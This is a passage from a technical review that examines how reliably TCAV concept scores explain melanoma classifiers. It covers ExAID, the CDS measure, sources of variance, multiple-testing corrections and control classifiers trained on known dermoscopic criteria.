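ExAID trains a CAV for each concept on Derm7pt and PH2 together, and automatically picks the layer at which that concept's linear classifier works best. For a new image, it then produces a sentence in three steps:

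1. The linear classifier gives the image a score for each concept, and ExAID rescales this score to a probability that the concept is present.
2. Two thresholds, set on the training images, turn the probability into "absent", "moderate evidence" or "strong evidence".
3. The sign of the concept sensitivity for the predicted diagnosis decides where the concept goes in the sentence. Concepts with a negative sign follow the word "despite".

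A sentence might therefore call a lesion a melanoma because of strong evidence of a blue-whitish veil, despite moderate evidence of regular dots. For the veil, the tool has computed that the activation lies on the veil side of a boundary, and that a small step further in that direction would raise the melanoma logit. Neither calculation measures how much the veil contributed to the prediction, though a dermatologist will probably read the sentence as a list of reasons. The sentence would read the same for a concept that was obvious in the image but had a positive sensitivity close to zero.

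If a CAV partly encodes the diagnosis, the sentences will be plausible for the wrong reason. Any image the network classifies as melanoma will tend to score high for veil, irregular streaks and atypical network together, and the explanation will list the criteria a dermatologist expects to see in a melanoma. Such an explanation would be most convincing when the diagnosis was right, but it would sound reasonable even when the diagnosis was wrong. Lucieri and colleagues report that the explanations were useful even for wrong predictions. That may be true, but it makes checking them against expert labels for each image more important.

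The choice of layer could also affect when ExAID uses the word "despite". If only pooling and a linear head follow the chosen layer, the sensitivity to a given concept has the same sign for every image, so a concept that follows "despite" in one melanoma explanation will follow it in all of them.

*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), a survey, describes ExAID as a transparent and understandable way to integrate AI into medical work. It covers the tool's parts and output, but not whether the sentences ExAID produces accurately describe the network.

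### Maps of where a concept is

ExAID shows a heat map next to the sentence. The method for making the map comes from *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020). The better of its two variants slides a black square of 30 × 30 pixels across the image in steps of 10 pixels and records how much the concept classifier's score changes at each position. The map shows where covering the image changes the score most. The other variant takes the tenth of the activations with the largest CAV weights and traces gradients from them back to the pixels.

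The researchers measured accuracy on artificial images that imitate skin lesions. Each image contains a large shape, the "lesion", with small overlapping shapes inside it, and certain combinations of small shapes define two classes. Because a program drew the images, the researchers knew exactly where each of the ten concepts was. In the best of three networks, the sliding square had an average recall (the share of a concept's area it identified) of 68%, and over 80% for most concepts that the classes depended on. The gradient variants had average recalls of 36% and 38%.

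The maps were much less precise than the recall suggests. The best overlap between a map and the true area was only 26% of the two areas combined. This is partly because the coarse square is often bigger than the shape it is meant to detect, and because the researchers drew the true areas as circles around each shape.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that more complex networks represent the concepts better. The maps were best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks, but the concept classifiers were least accurate there, at 72.8%, compared with 81.1% in ResNet-50 and 85.7% in the simpler VGG16. A network can therefore have better maps but less accurate CAVs, so reporting one measure doesn't replace reporting the other.

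The paper contains no skin images. Its second test used a network that classified photographs of celebrities by gender, and the maps showed that several vectors were misnamed. The "sideburns" vector responded to beards in general, the network rarely distinguished goatees from moustaches, and the "bald" vector sometimes responded to hats. Lucieri and colleagues point out that recognising men did not require the network to distinguish styles of facial hair.

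A melanoma classifier may also have little need to distinguish irregular streaks from the edge of an atypical network. A map for irregular streaks that covers the whole lesion would suggest that it doesn't distinguish them. A map that follows the edge would support the CAV, but it would show only where the streak classifier gets its evidence. This is because the map records how the concept score changes as a square slides across the image, not how the melanoma logit changes.

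ExAID replaces the black square with a blurred patch that fades out at the edges, because a sharp black square is unlike anything in the training images and can change the score by itself.

### Forty-eight networks and the concept detection score

TCAV scores from one network may not hold for others, so Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) tested 48 networks in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They took 16 network designs based on VGG16, VGG19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and trained each on three collections of melanoma and nevus images (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). The collections come from different hospitals and were taken with different camera settings. Classifiers usually lose accuracy when they move from one such collection to another, and the researchers wanted to know whether TCAV scores change too.

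The concepts, all from Derm7pt, were the benign and suspicious forms of pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules, plus veil and regression structures. For each neural network, the researchers trained 20 logistic regression classifiers per concept. For comparison, they trained 160 classifiers on randomly labelled images from ISIC 2018.

The concept classifiers had a mean F1 score of 0.705, against 0.510 for the random ones. Schwinghammer and colleagues take this as confirmation that the networks encode the concepts. But on balanced sets, a vector that perfectly captured the diagnosis and nothing else would average about 0.70 over the same eight concepts, going by the melanoma shares in the table above. Real networks separate melanomas imperfectly, so some of the 0.705 may well come from the criteria, but it is impossible to tell how much. The paper describes the test sets as balanced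 in one passage and unbalanced in another, which affects how to interpret the F1 scores.

Of the TCAV scores, 78.1% differed significantly from the baseline of 0.5. The remaining fifth also went into the summary measure, the concept detection score (CDS). With eight concepts, two diagnoses and 20 runs per network, there were too many scores to compare one by one, and a "good" score could be near 1 or near 0 depending on the concept. The CDS flips the scores that ought to be low and averages them. For a group of concepts $C_B$ (the three benign ones or the five suspicious ones), target images of diagnosis $k$ and $w = 20$ runs,

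$$\mathrm{CDS}_{B,k} = \frac{1}{w\,|C_B|} \sum_{i=1}^{w} \sum_{c \in C_B} s_{c,k,i}$$

where $s_{c,k,i}$ is the TCAV score if concept $c$ points to diagnosis $k$, and one minus the TCAV score if it points to the other diagnosis. A CDS of 1 therefore means that every CAV gave the direction in the checklist.

The CDS measures agreement with the checklist, so its name is misleading. If a network detected irregular streaks perfectly but treated them as a sign of a nevus, the streaks would lower its CDS. The average can also hide a disagreement. Five suspicious criteria with melanoma scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a CDS of 0.8, and so do five criteria that each score 0.8, although the first network treats one criterion as evidence against melanoma.

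For each group of 16 networks, Schwinghammer and colleagues compared the median CDS on different target collections. The medians differed by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Individual networks varied more. The table gives the largest difference between target collections for any one network, with the mean over the 16 networks in brackets.

| Networks trained on | Benign criteria, nevi | Benign criteria, melanomas | Suspicious criteria, nevi | Suspicious criteria, melanomas |
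|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCN20000 | 0.063 (0.022) | 0.047 (0.021) | 0.052 (0.021) | 0.096 (0.031) |
| HAM10000 | 0.063 (0.019) | 0.238 (0.050) | 0.141 (0.033) | 0.226 (0.056) |
| MSK | 0.066 (0.028) | 0.106 (0.035) | 0.076 (0.031) | 0.068 (0.028) |

The value of 0.238 came from a network trained on HAM10000. It is an average over 60 scores (three benign criteria, 20 runs each), so it is equivalent to about 14 of the 60 CAVs switching from 0 to 1. For most networks, though, the source collection of the target images made little difference. The training collection mattered more, with networks trained on BCN20000 having the highest CDS overall and those trained on MSK the lowest.

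### Whether the stability comes from the layer

Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that concept knowledge is largely independent of the images used to measure it, and that TCAV can be used on new collections without extra effort. Their choice of layer may explain part of this result, because in every network they computed the CAVs close to the output, at the first regularisation or flattening layer after the last convolutional layer.

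The paper does not describe the layers after the tested one, so whether they were linear has to be inferred from the results. If only a linear head followed, every score would be 0 or 1, and identical on all three collections, so every difference in the table would be exactly zero. The median differences over the 16 networks run from 0.013 to 0.030, so at least half of the networks in each comparison showed some difference and must have had something non-linear after the tested layer.

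One or two extra layers would not remove the problem. Suppose a single hidden layer of ReLU units sits between the tested layer and the output. Each unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the gradient depends only on which units are active. If melanomas from Barcelona and New York activate mostly the same units, their gradients, and therefore their scores, are nearly the same. We would expect the small differences in the table from such a head, but also from networks that used the criteria in the same way everywhere, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

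Computing the CDS on images without lesions would show how much of the stability is automatic. Repeating the comparison at a middle layer would show whether the stability persists where gradients vary between images.

Schwinghammer and colleagues stress that concept scores stay stable on new collections while accuracy drops. If a classifier gets worse in a new hospital but its concept scores don't change, the hospital could not use those scores as a warning. The experiment also changed only the target images and took the concept images from Derm7pt throughout, so the result does not cover a change in the concept set.

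Schwinghammer and colleagues list 183 Derm7pt images with regression structures, but Lucieri and colleagues list 233 for what should be the same melanomas and nevi. The other counts agree to within two images. The veil count is also 183, so someone most likely copied it into the wrong row. If 183 images were really used, about 50 images with regression were in the negative pool, which would have weakened the regression CAV.

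### MelanomaNet

*MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) used different concepts, taken from the ABCDE rule that doctors also teach to patients: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter and evolution. Assessing evolution requires several photographs over time, so the concept test covers the other four. The classifier, an EfficientNet V2-M, sorts ISIC 2019 images into eight diagnoses with an accuracy of 85.6% and recognises 74.5% of melanomas.

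Ilyosbekov calls the concept method FastCAV, but the published FastCAV uses a difference of means. The paper instead describes training a linear classifier for each concept. The paper reports no held-out accuracy for the CAVs, no repeated runs and no random CAVs, so it is unclear whether any of the four scores differs from chance.

The paper defines the TCAV score in the usual way, as a share of images, yet the printed scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It gives two examples:

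| Concept | Nevus, 94.5% confidence | Melanoma, 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large diameter | +2.29 | +5.32 |
| Multiple colours | +0.53 | −0.74 |
| Irregular border | −1.31 | −0.33 |
| Asymmetry | −1.43 | −2.77 |

According to the paper, a positive score means that the concept supports the prediction. Three of the four warning signs, asymmetry, border and colour, therefore count against melanoma in a lesion that the network classifies as melanoma with complete confidence. If the scores reflect the individual lesion, this could make sense for asymmetry and border, because a separate program measured the lesion as fairly symmetrical with a regular edge. But the same program found six colours, so this would not explain why colour counts against the diagnosis.

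The scores may not describe the individual lesion. Ilyosbekov computed the CAVs on the 1,280 pooled features, which are followed only by dropout (inactive when the network makes predictions) and a linear layer. If the scores are concept sensitivities, they are the same for every image with the same predicted diagnosis, and "large diameter" would support every melanoma prediction with the same score of 5.32, even for tiny lesions. If the scores are something else, such as the image's position along the CAV, they show what the network encodes but not whether it uses that information to make predictions.

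Diameter is a doubtful concept because the program measures it in pixels, and a lesion fills more pixels when the camera is closer or someone has cropped the picture. A large-diameter CAV built on these measurements would partly encode the photograph's magnification. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network's reasoning follows clinical logic.

### Criteria without a score

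The three studies that computed scores for named concepts covered the checklist unevenly.

| Criterion | Lucieri and colleagues, 2020 | Schwinghammer and colleagues | Ilyosbekov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blue-whitish veil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vascular pattern | No | No | No |
| Streaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dots and globules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blotches (pigmentation) | No | No | No |
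| Regression structures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asymmetry and colours | PH2 only | No | Yes |
| Border and diameter | No | No | Yes |

None of them tested vascular structures or blotches. Omitting vessels is more serious, since an atypical vascular pattern is a major criterion. Neither Lucieri and colleagues nor Schwinghammer and colleagues explain the choice. A shortage of images may partly explain the omission of vessels, because only 71 Derm7pt images show dotted or irregular linear vessels. It can't explain the omission of blotches, since 305 images show irregular ones.

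Later work has begun to fill the gap. Aslam and colleagues included pigmentation and trained 30 CAVs per concept, but they reported only how closely the scores agree and how widely they vary, not the score for each criterion. Rahman and colleagues tested all seven criteria, and some of their classifiers had been trained to use a known criterion.

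## How far the score depends on the example images and the random draw

Two people can test the same melanoma classifier for the same criterion and get different TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which could lead to contradictory conclusions about the concept. The score varies with the collection that supplies the concept images, the images chosen from it, the negative images, the size of both sets, the layer, and the random seed used to train the classifier. The usual remedy is to repeat the run with new negative images and average the scores, but this only addresses the variation due to the choice of negative images.

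### Another collection of concept images

Concept-based methods explain a trained network using labelled images, which Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues call the "probe dataset" in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). They found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations, and suggest that an explanation does not generalise outside the dataset that produced it. For CAVs in particular, Wenkmann and Garreau summarise the finding as low cosine similarity between vectors trained for the same concept on different probe datasets.

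To check this for regression structures, a user can train one CAV on Derm7pt and another on PH2 at the same layer and compute their cosine. A low cosine does not prove that the collections disagree, because sampling noise also lowers it. Suppose that both collections share the same true difference between concept and negative activations, with length $D$, and that two difference-of-means CAVs estimate it with total noise variances $V_1$ and $V_2$. Their cosine is then roughly

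$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{D^2}{\sqrt{(D^2 + V_1)(D^2 + V_2)}}$$

If both noise variances equal $D^2$, the cosine is only 0.5. A fairer benchmark is the cosine between two CAVs trained on separate sets of 25 Derm7pt images, as many as PH2 offers. If the PH2 vector is much further from the Derm7pt vectors than they are from each other, the collection makes a difference. Lucieri and colleagues got the same directions of effect from both collections, but matching scores are weaker evidence of agreement, because two vectors can both raise the melanoma logit and still be almost perpendicular.

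Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, and they argue for using only easily learnable concepts. Most criteria in the seven-point checklist would probably not meet that standard. Yan and colleagues' clinical CAVs were far less accurate than their artifact CAVs, so keeping only the easy concepts would leave a test that mainly covers artifacts such as rulers and hair. It seems better to keep the criteria and report the held-out accuracy beside each score.

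### How fast the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau proved how the noise from the negative images shrinks. Let $v_N$ be the CAV that logistic regression fits with $N$ random negatives, before scaling to unit length, and let $v_\infty$ be the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. Then

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

For large $N$, the errors are approximately normal with covariance $\Sigma/N$. The proof assumes that the concept images are fixed, the CAV converges, the negatives lie on all sides of the average concept image, and extreme activations are rare. Wenkmann and Garreau tested the result on image, text and tabular data with 10 to 300 negatives, and the variance of the CAV fell at about the predicted rate. On tabular data, a stronger penalty on large weights made the CAV vary less, while the random starting point of the fit had little effect.

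The assumption of fixed concept images hides the main difficulty in dermoscopy. For a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance when both sets are random samples:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

Here $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ describe how much activations vary within the concept and negative image sets, and $n_C$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of images in each set. Adding negative images shrinks only the second term. The table gives the formula's values for PH2 and Derm7pt as multiples of the variance of a single image's activation, assuming that activations vary equally in both image sets.

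| Concept images | As many negatives as concept images | All images without the concept | Unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2, regression (25) | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| PH2, streaks (30) | 0.067 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Derm7pt, regression, 60 drawn | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Derm7pt, regression, all 253 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Even with unlimited negatives, the PH2 vector for regression would be noisier than a Derm7pt vector from 60 positive and 60 negative images. Using all 175 PH2 images without regression as negatives gives most of the noise reduction possible from adding negatives. In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images and found that using more of them also generally made the CAV more stable. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

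### Different negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau draw their negatives at random from the training set, where a concept such as stripes is rare, but dermoscopic criteria are common. For example, about 44% of negatives drawn at random from Derm7pt would show irregular dots and globules. The difference of means would keep its direction but shrink to 56% of its length, so the user would need about three times as many images for the same relative precision. Negatives for a checklist criterion should therefore come only from images in which the experts marked it absent or benign.

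Redrawing negative examples of the same kind shows how noisy the score is. Scores from different kinds of negative examples, such as images with regular streaks and images with no streaks, should not be averaged, because they measure different things.

The make-up of the example sets can change the score considerably. In their bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues computed one reference vector from all images with and without an attribute, and another by averaging the within-species contrasts. The share of images with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two, because some species have the attribute more often than others. In skin lesions, diagnosis corresponds to species. Pfau and colleagues require the same number of images from each class in every concept set, which here would mean equal numbers of melanomas in the concept and negative sets.

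### A steady vector with an unsteady score

Because concept sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score need not settle in the same way. Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ now counts all the images used for the CAV. The probability of a positive sensitivity is then

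$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the variance of the image's vote is $p(1-p)$. If the concept has any true effect on the image, $p$ moves towards 0 or 1 as $N$ grows and the variance disappears. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, $p$ stays at 0.5 and the variance at 0.25 however many images the user adds. Wenkmann and Garreau found the same thing from the other side. In most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the CAV became steadier, which they largely attribute to borderline target images with sensitivities close to zero.

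They fitted curves to the score variance for three texture concepts in ResNet-50. The next table shows the standard deviations of the score calculated from their curves for the third block. The last column is extrapolated beyond the 300 negatives they tested.

| Way of fitting the CAV | 60 negatives | 300 negatives | Unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
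| Linear SVM | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| Difference of means | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

With an SVM, using five times as many negatives barely changes the spread. Aslam and colleagues likewise attribute the instability of TCAV scores to the classifier that produces the CAV, and report that the difference of means gives a smaller standard deviation and more significant results. This is a good reason to use the difference of means when only the negatives vary, though a stable CAV can still point in the wrong direction. Dermoscopic scores probably vary more than those in the table, because stripes are much easier to detect than irregular streaks.

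### One large run or several small ones

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed supply of random images into several sets, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. Schnoor and colleagues, who prefer a single CAV, object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier and pull its score towards 0.5.

Their model shows when each is right. If a CAV trained on all the images has $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$ for a melanoma, it gives the correct positive sign 98% of the time, with a variance of 0.022. Four CAVs trained on a quarter of the images each are individually right only 84% of the time, and their average has a variance of 0.033, so splitting makes the score both more biased and more variable. For a neutral concept, with $\mu = 0$, splitting helps because the variance drops from 0.25 to 0.0625.

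The two recommendations also differ in what they assume is scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau have plenty of negatives and reuse the same concept images in every run, while Schnoor and colleagues divide both sets. Twenty-five images of regression structures are too few to divide usefully into four sets. For the checklist criteria, it is better to train one CAV on all suitable images and estimate its uncertainty separately.

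### Layers, overlapping criteria and position

Wenkmann and Garreau credit Nicolson and colleagues' *Explaining Explainability* with finding three other problems with CAVs. The same concept gives different directions at different layers, vectors for related concepts are entangled, and a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appears.

CAVs from two layers have different numbers of entries, so a user cannot compare them by cosine similarity. The user can instead move an image's activation along the earlier layer's CAV, run the result through the layers in between, and check whether the activation at the later layer moves along that layer's CAV. If it does not, the two scores measure different features, even though both are labelled with the same concept. Comparing the direction of a concept's effect is easier. Pfau and colleagues, using their RCAV method on photographs, found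 that this direction stayed the same across layers for six of seven concepts.

The cosines between the criteria's CAVs at one layer show how entangled the criteria are. If the vectors for atypical network and irregular streaks have a cosine of 0.8, high scores for both are nearly a single finding. The user can repeat the streak test without the images that also show an atypical network and see how much the score changes.

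Dermoscopy photographs have no natural top or bottom, so rotating every concept image by 90 degrees leaves the lesion's criteria unchanged. A large change in the score after rotation would mean that the CAV depends on the layout of the images. Averaging activations over the grid should reduce this dependence because it discards position within the layer.

### Another training run

Two classifiers trained on the same images with different random seeds can have the same AUC and use different features. Whether that difference counts as noise depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know about the one network it has bought doesn't need to test others, but the claim that networks trained on ISIC images use the blue-whitish veil needs to be tested with several seeds.

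There is little evidence on this point. Schnoor and colleagues used three network seeds in their bird experiment, but they kept the image features of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and refitted only the classification head. Retraining the whole network could change much more. Schwinghammer and colleagues had only one network for each combination of design and training collection, so the differences they found between designs include differences between seeds.

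The cleanest way to measure how much the score varies is to retrain the whole classifier about five times. Suppose the five networks score 0.82, 0.74, 0.60, 0.88 and 0.71 for irregular streaks, each with its own draw of example images. The standard deviation is 0.107 and the variance 0.0115. If redrawing the images for a single network gives a standard deviation of 0.05, the images account for a variance of 0.0025. The remaining 0.009, almost four fifths of the total, comes from the training run. With only five networks, that share is a rough estimate.

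### Twenty runs from twenty-five images

At a layer with a constant gradient, every run scores 0 or 1. Suppose a user tests PH2 regression structures there in 20 runs, and 13 score 1. The mean is 0.65, and if the runs are independent its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20}} = 0.107$$

A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, goes from 0.44 to 0.86. It includes 0.5, so the test is inconclusive. The user then does 200 runs, and 130 of them score 1. The mean is the same, but the interval is now 0.58 to 0.72 and the p-value against 0.5 is about 0.00002. The apparent certainty came from doing more runs with the same 25 images of regression.

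The runs are not independent because they share images. Suppose every run uses all 25 concept images and draws 25 negatives from the other 175. With a difference of means and equal variances, the correlation between the sensitivities of two runs is the noise they share divided by the noise in each:

$$\rho = \frac{1/25 + 1/175}{1/25 + 1/25} = 0.57$$

Turning the sensitivities into zeros and ones lowers the correlation to about 0.39 for a neutral concept. For $s$ runs with a correlation of $r$ between their scores, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

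$$s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{s}{1 + (s-1)\,r}$$

This is 2.4 for 20 runs and 2.6 for 200 runs. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.3 in both cases, and the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

The small p-value shows only that, with these 25 images of regression, more than half of the possible draws of negatives give a positive score. A claim about the criterion needs evidence that 25 such images from another hospital would give the same result, which this test does not provide.

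The mean also depends on set size. If the 0.65 came from independent sets of 25, the formula for $p$ would predict 0.78 from sets of 100 and 0.94 from sets of 400, for the same classifier and criterion. Saturated scores from studies with different set sizes are therefore not comparable.

Testing with separate sets of concept images gives better evidence than repeated runs on the same set. Derm7pt has enough images for seven sets of 60 with irregular dots and globules, five with irregular blotches, four each with irregular streaks and regression structures, and three each with an atypical network and a veil. It has enough for only one set with dotted or irregular linear vessels.

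If only one set of example images exists, the user can draw bootstrap samples, each with as many images as the set and picked from it with replacement, then train a new CAV and compute a score for each sample. The standard deviation of these scores estimates how much the result would change with other images. Dividing it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples would be wrong, because the estimate would then shrink as more samples were drawn, even though no new images had been added.

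### Many criteria, layers and classes

Testing seven criteria at three layers for two diagnoses makes 42 comparisons. If no criterion had any effect, about two of them would still pass at the 0.05 level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 88%. The real chance is lower because scores for melanoma and nevus mirror each other and neighbouring layers tend to agree, but the expected number of false findings is still about two. False findings also tend to cluster, and the same accidental result at several layers can look like confirmation.

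A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to $0.05/42 = 0.0012$. The 200 runs above would still pass easily, because correcting for the number of tests does not fix a wrong p-value. When Pfau and colleagues applied the correction to their shark and apron tests, the ordinary t-test still found every result significant.

Their permutation test needs more shuffles as the number of comparisons grows. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, which is too large to pass with 42 tests. A criterion could therefore pass only if no shuffled CAV matched its score, and the formula would then give a p-value of exactly zero, which overstates the evidence. At least 840 shuffles are needed for a criterion to pass with one match.

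Choosing the layer after seeing the scores also adds uncounted tests. It is safer to name one layer, one diagnosis and the criteria in advance and treat everything else as exploratory. A short list of concepts is also easier to read. In the human studies by Ramaswamy and colleagues, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and the checklist and common artifacts together fall well below that number.

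### A reporting procedure

1. Fix the main analysis before computing any score: the layer, the diagnosis, the criteria and the kind of negative image. Give the number of images and the CAV's held-out accuracy for each criterion.
2. Swap the collection. Compute the score with concept images from Derm7pt and from PH2 where both have labels, and give both scores without pooling them.
3. Swap the concept images and the negatives separately. Use separate sets of concept images where there are enough and bootstrap samples elsewhere. Report a change in the kind of negative, such as benign form instead of absent, as a different test.
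4. Vary the set size, for example 25, 50 and 100 images of each kind. A score that keeps moving away from 0.5 has not settled, and one that stays near 0.5 may belong to a neutral concept or to a mixture of images with opposite effects.
5. Retrain the classifier with about five seeds if the claim is about a kind of classifier. Repeat the test on each.
6. Report the range from each swap next to the main score, and correct the p-values for every comparison made, including the layers that were left out of the final table.

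An entry for irregular streaks might then read "0.74 on Derm7pt, 0.63 to 0.81 over four separate concept sets, 0.58 to 0.86 over five training runs, 0.49 on PH2 with 30 images". The PH2 figure would be too uncertain to contradict the others, and the entry would still be evidence only that this CAV tends to raise the melanoma logit.

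## Testing the method on classifiers trained to use a known criterion

A TCAV score for irregular streaks can be consistent across concept sets and training runs and still be wrong. This is hard to check on a melanoma classifier because nobody knows which criteria it uses. One solution is to test TCAV on a classifier trained to use a known criterion. For example, a classifier can be trained to separate lesions with an atypical pigment network from lesions without one, then scored with TCAV on all seven checklist criteria. Pigment network should get the highest score in this positive control. A negative control is a classifier trained on labels unrelated to the images, such as melanoma labels shuffled among them, and no criterion should stand out in its scores.

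A test needs both positive and negative controls, because a method that ranked pigment network first for every classifier would pass the positive control above, and a method that never found anything would pass every negative control.

### Captions, bars and bathrooms

Kim and colleagues ran an early version of this test with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words, then tested them on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture. All four networks used the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the training captions became less reliable.

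Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars were a harder case because colour and orientation occupy the same pixels. Even when colour was only weakly linked to the class, with 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones red, TCAV gave it a score of 0.76, although changing the colour had no effect on the output. They also pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, more often in one class than the other. In four versions of the dataset, the object's true effect on the predicted probability was 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, while the TCAV scores were 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. The scores rank the effects correctly but barely reflect that the largest is about five times the smallest.

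These signals were all artificial, as were the hospital tags and timestamps used in the studies on artifacts. Rahman and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested concept explanations of dermatology classifiers on controls trained to detect clinical criteria, so they built such controls.

### Building the controls

ISIC 2020 has no labels for the checklist criteria, so Rahman and colleagues generated them with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the criteria and then derives its diagnosis from those predictions. The model's mean AUC for the criteria was 0.822 on the Derm7pt test images. Its predictions for the ISIC images are pseudo-labels, meaning that a model assigned them, not a person.

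They trained and tested three kinds of network on 584 melanomas and 5,840 benign lesions, split by patient into training, validation and test images. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 196 patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. Six melanoma classifiers, two of each kind, reached AUCs of 0.870 to 0.913. They trained the controls the same way, but with different labels.

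The TCAV tests used three kinds of concept set for each criterion. The first contained 100 ISIC training images from the tenth of all lesions with the highest pseudo-labels, and the second contained 100 from the equivalent tenth of benign lesions. The third contained 60 Derm7pt images labelled by experts. Each criterion had 20 runs with new images, at a middle layer and a late layer of each network. The target images were 166 held-out melanomas and, separately, 166 benign lesions.

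Before the run, they set a rule for passing a control. In at least 6 of 8 settings, the control's own criterion had to have the highest mean score of the seven and differ significantly from random CAVs. The settings combine two layers, two kinds of ISIC concept set and two sets of target images. The Derm7pt concept sets did not count toward the rule. If the settings were independent, a method that picked a criterion at random would pass about once in 5,500 tries. They are not independent, because they share a classifier and a source of labels.

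The middle layer supplies only four settings, so under this rule a ResNet-50 control needs at least two more from the last layer to pass. Every run in the last layer scores exactly 0 or 1, so several criteria can tie at a mean of 1. Rahman and colleagues broke such ties by comparing the average cosine between each criterion's CAV and the gradient, so their rule depends partly on that cosine instead of the TCAV score.

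### A veil control that was mostly about vessels

For the first positive controls, Rahman and colleagues trained one network for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. Each network learned to separate the quarter of training images with the highest pseudo-labels for its criterion from the quarter with the lowest.

This could not work for veil. The median veil pseudo-label was 0.0004, and only 41 of the 33,126 images in ISIC 2020 reached 0.5, so the "high" quarter consisted mostly of lesions without a veil. The two quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures and −1.12 in pigment network, so a network trained on them had much better cues than the veil.

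TCAV nevertheless named veil in 6 of 8 settings and passed. The reason is that the same pseudo-label supplied both the control's training labels and the images for the veil CAV. The three differences can be treated as coordinates for veil, vessels and pigment network, ignoring the other four criteria:

$$\frac{(0.33,\ 1.22,\ -1.12)}{1.69} = (0.20,\ 0.72,\ -0.66)$$

If the control learned this mixture, its gradient points in the mixture's direction. A CAV for veil alone, $(1, 0, 0)$, would have a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient, and a CAV for vessels alone would have 0.72, so a test with these CAVs would rank vessels above veil. But a veil CAV built from images with high veil pseudo-labels contains much the same mixture, so its cosine with the gradient is close to 1 and veil ranks first. The control then passes the test because the same pseudo-labels were used to train it and to build the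 CAV.

This test can easily become circular by accident. If researchers train a control classifier on the Derm7pt streak labels and use the same labels to choose the concept images, the method will pass the test regardless of which features correlate with those labels.

### Sixteen matched controls

Rahman and colleagues fixed the design by training on matched pairs, chosen as described earlier for concept sets. Within these pairs, the target criterion differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations, and no other criterion differed by more than 0.158 standard deviations. They trained four control classifiers each for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, using three ResNet-50 networks with different seeds and one ViT-B/16 per criterion. The controls learned their task, with test AUCs of 0.909 to 0.998.

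TCAV passed on 11 of the 16 controls. It failed on all four ViT-B/16 controls and on one of the 12 convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 trained on pigmentation.

A probable cause of the transformer failures is how the test averaged activations. In this design, the logit depends only on an extra token, the class token, so the 196 patch tokens cannot affect it after the last block. Rahman and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens, so at that layer the CAV mostly describes activations that cannot change the output. The middle layer alone has fewer than the six settings needed to pass the control, so failure at the last block is enough to fail it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the failures came from how the test was implemented.

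They also ran Captum's version with its default settings, only at the later of the two layers. It passed none of the three matched controls they tried, and 95.8% of its scores were saturated. Captum's output has no cosine to break ties, so the order in which the criteria were listed decided them. This affected two settings of the pigmentation quartile control, which would have passed if a tie for first place had counted. These results are weak evidence about TCAV at a layer where scores can vary, but many users will run the library with these defaults.

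Another check compared profiles, the lists of effects a method reports for one classifier across all criteria and settings. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. TCAV profiles had a mean correlation of 0.318 between networks of the same kind trained with different seeds, and 0.072 between different classifiers. For pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds, two other methods gave correlations of 0.883 and 0.976. Most of the disagreement between the TCAV profiles of same-kind networks therefore probably comes from TCAV rather than from differences in how the networks use the criteria.

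### What a classifier with shuffled labels shows

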